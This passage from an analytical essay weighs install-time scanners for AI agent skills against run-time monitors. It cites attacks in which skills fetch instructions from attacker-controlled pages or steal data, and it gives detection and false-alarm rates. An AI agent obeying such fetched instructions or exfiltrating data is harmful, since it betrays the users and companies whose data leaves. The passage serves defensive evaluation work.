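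Attack studies such as *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) argue that testers should assess the path that data and instructions take across skills, not each skill alone. Software built by Wang, Qian and colleagues checks a whole set of skills at installation in less than a millisecond, but about four in five of its matches would be false alarms that waste a reviewer's time.

### What defenders of scanners can reply

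Defenders of scanners can argue that critics blame these tools for failures no admission check could prevent. A scanner can't check a web page that doesn't exist yet or predict which other skills a company will install. Nor is it an error for a scanner to pass a non-malicious skill that breaks one company's rules. Researchers who study the risks of combining skills mostly agree. Wang, Qian and colleagues present their check as a supplement to scanning single skills.

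The reply is less convincing for AIR's skill, because a scanner could have warned that the skill took instructions from a page its author controlled. But a rule against every skill that contacts an outside server would reject too many, since 70.5% of skills in the ClawHub sample showed signs of doing so. A narrower rule against skills that fetch instructions rather than data would probably reject fewer, though none of these studies measured its error rates.

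Run-time defences have large gaps too. The fixed list of approved destinations in *RuntimeTickets* let through 75% of attempted attacks, while Cisco's scanner with a language model stopped all 36 data-theft skills before any agent could load them. Scanning therefore did better against data theft than a common form of run-time control. However, the scanner also rejected a fifth of benign skills, and with only 36 data-theft skills tested, its true false-admission rate for them could still be up to about 8%. *RuntimeTickets* itself checks only what leaves the computer, so it wouldn't stop a skill from deleting local files.

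Rejecting a malicious skill prevents every later run of it, whereas a monitor has to work on each run. If an admitted skill has a 1% chance of doing harm per run, and the runs are independent, it has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once in 100 runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A monitor that halved the risk per run would lower that only to 39%, while a scanner that rejected half of such skills would halve the expected number that ever do harm.
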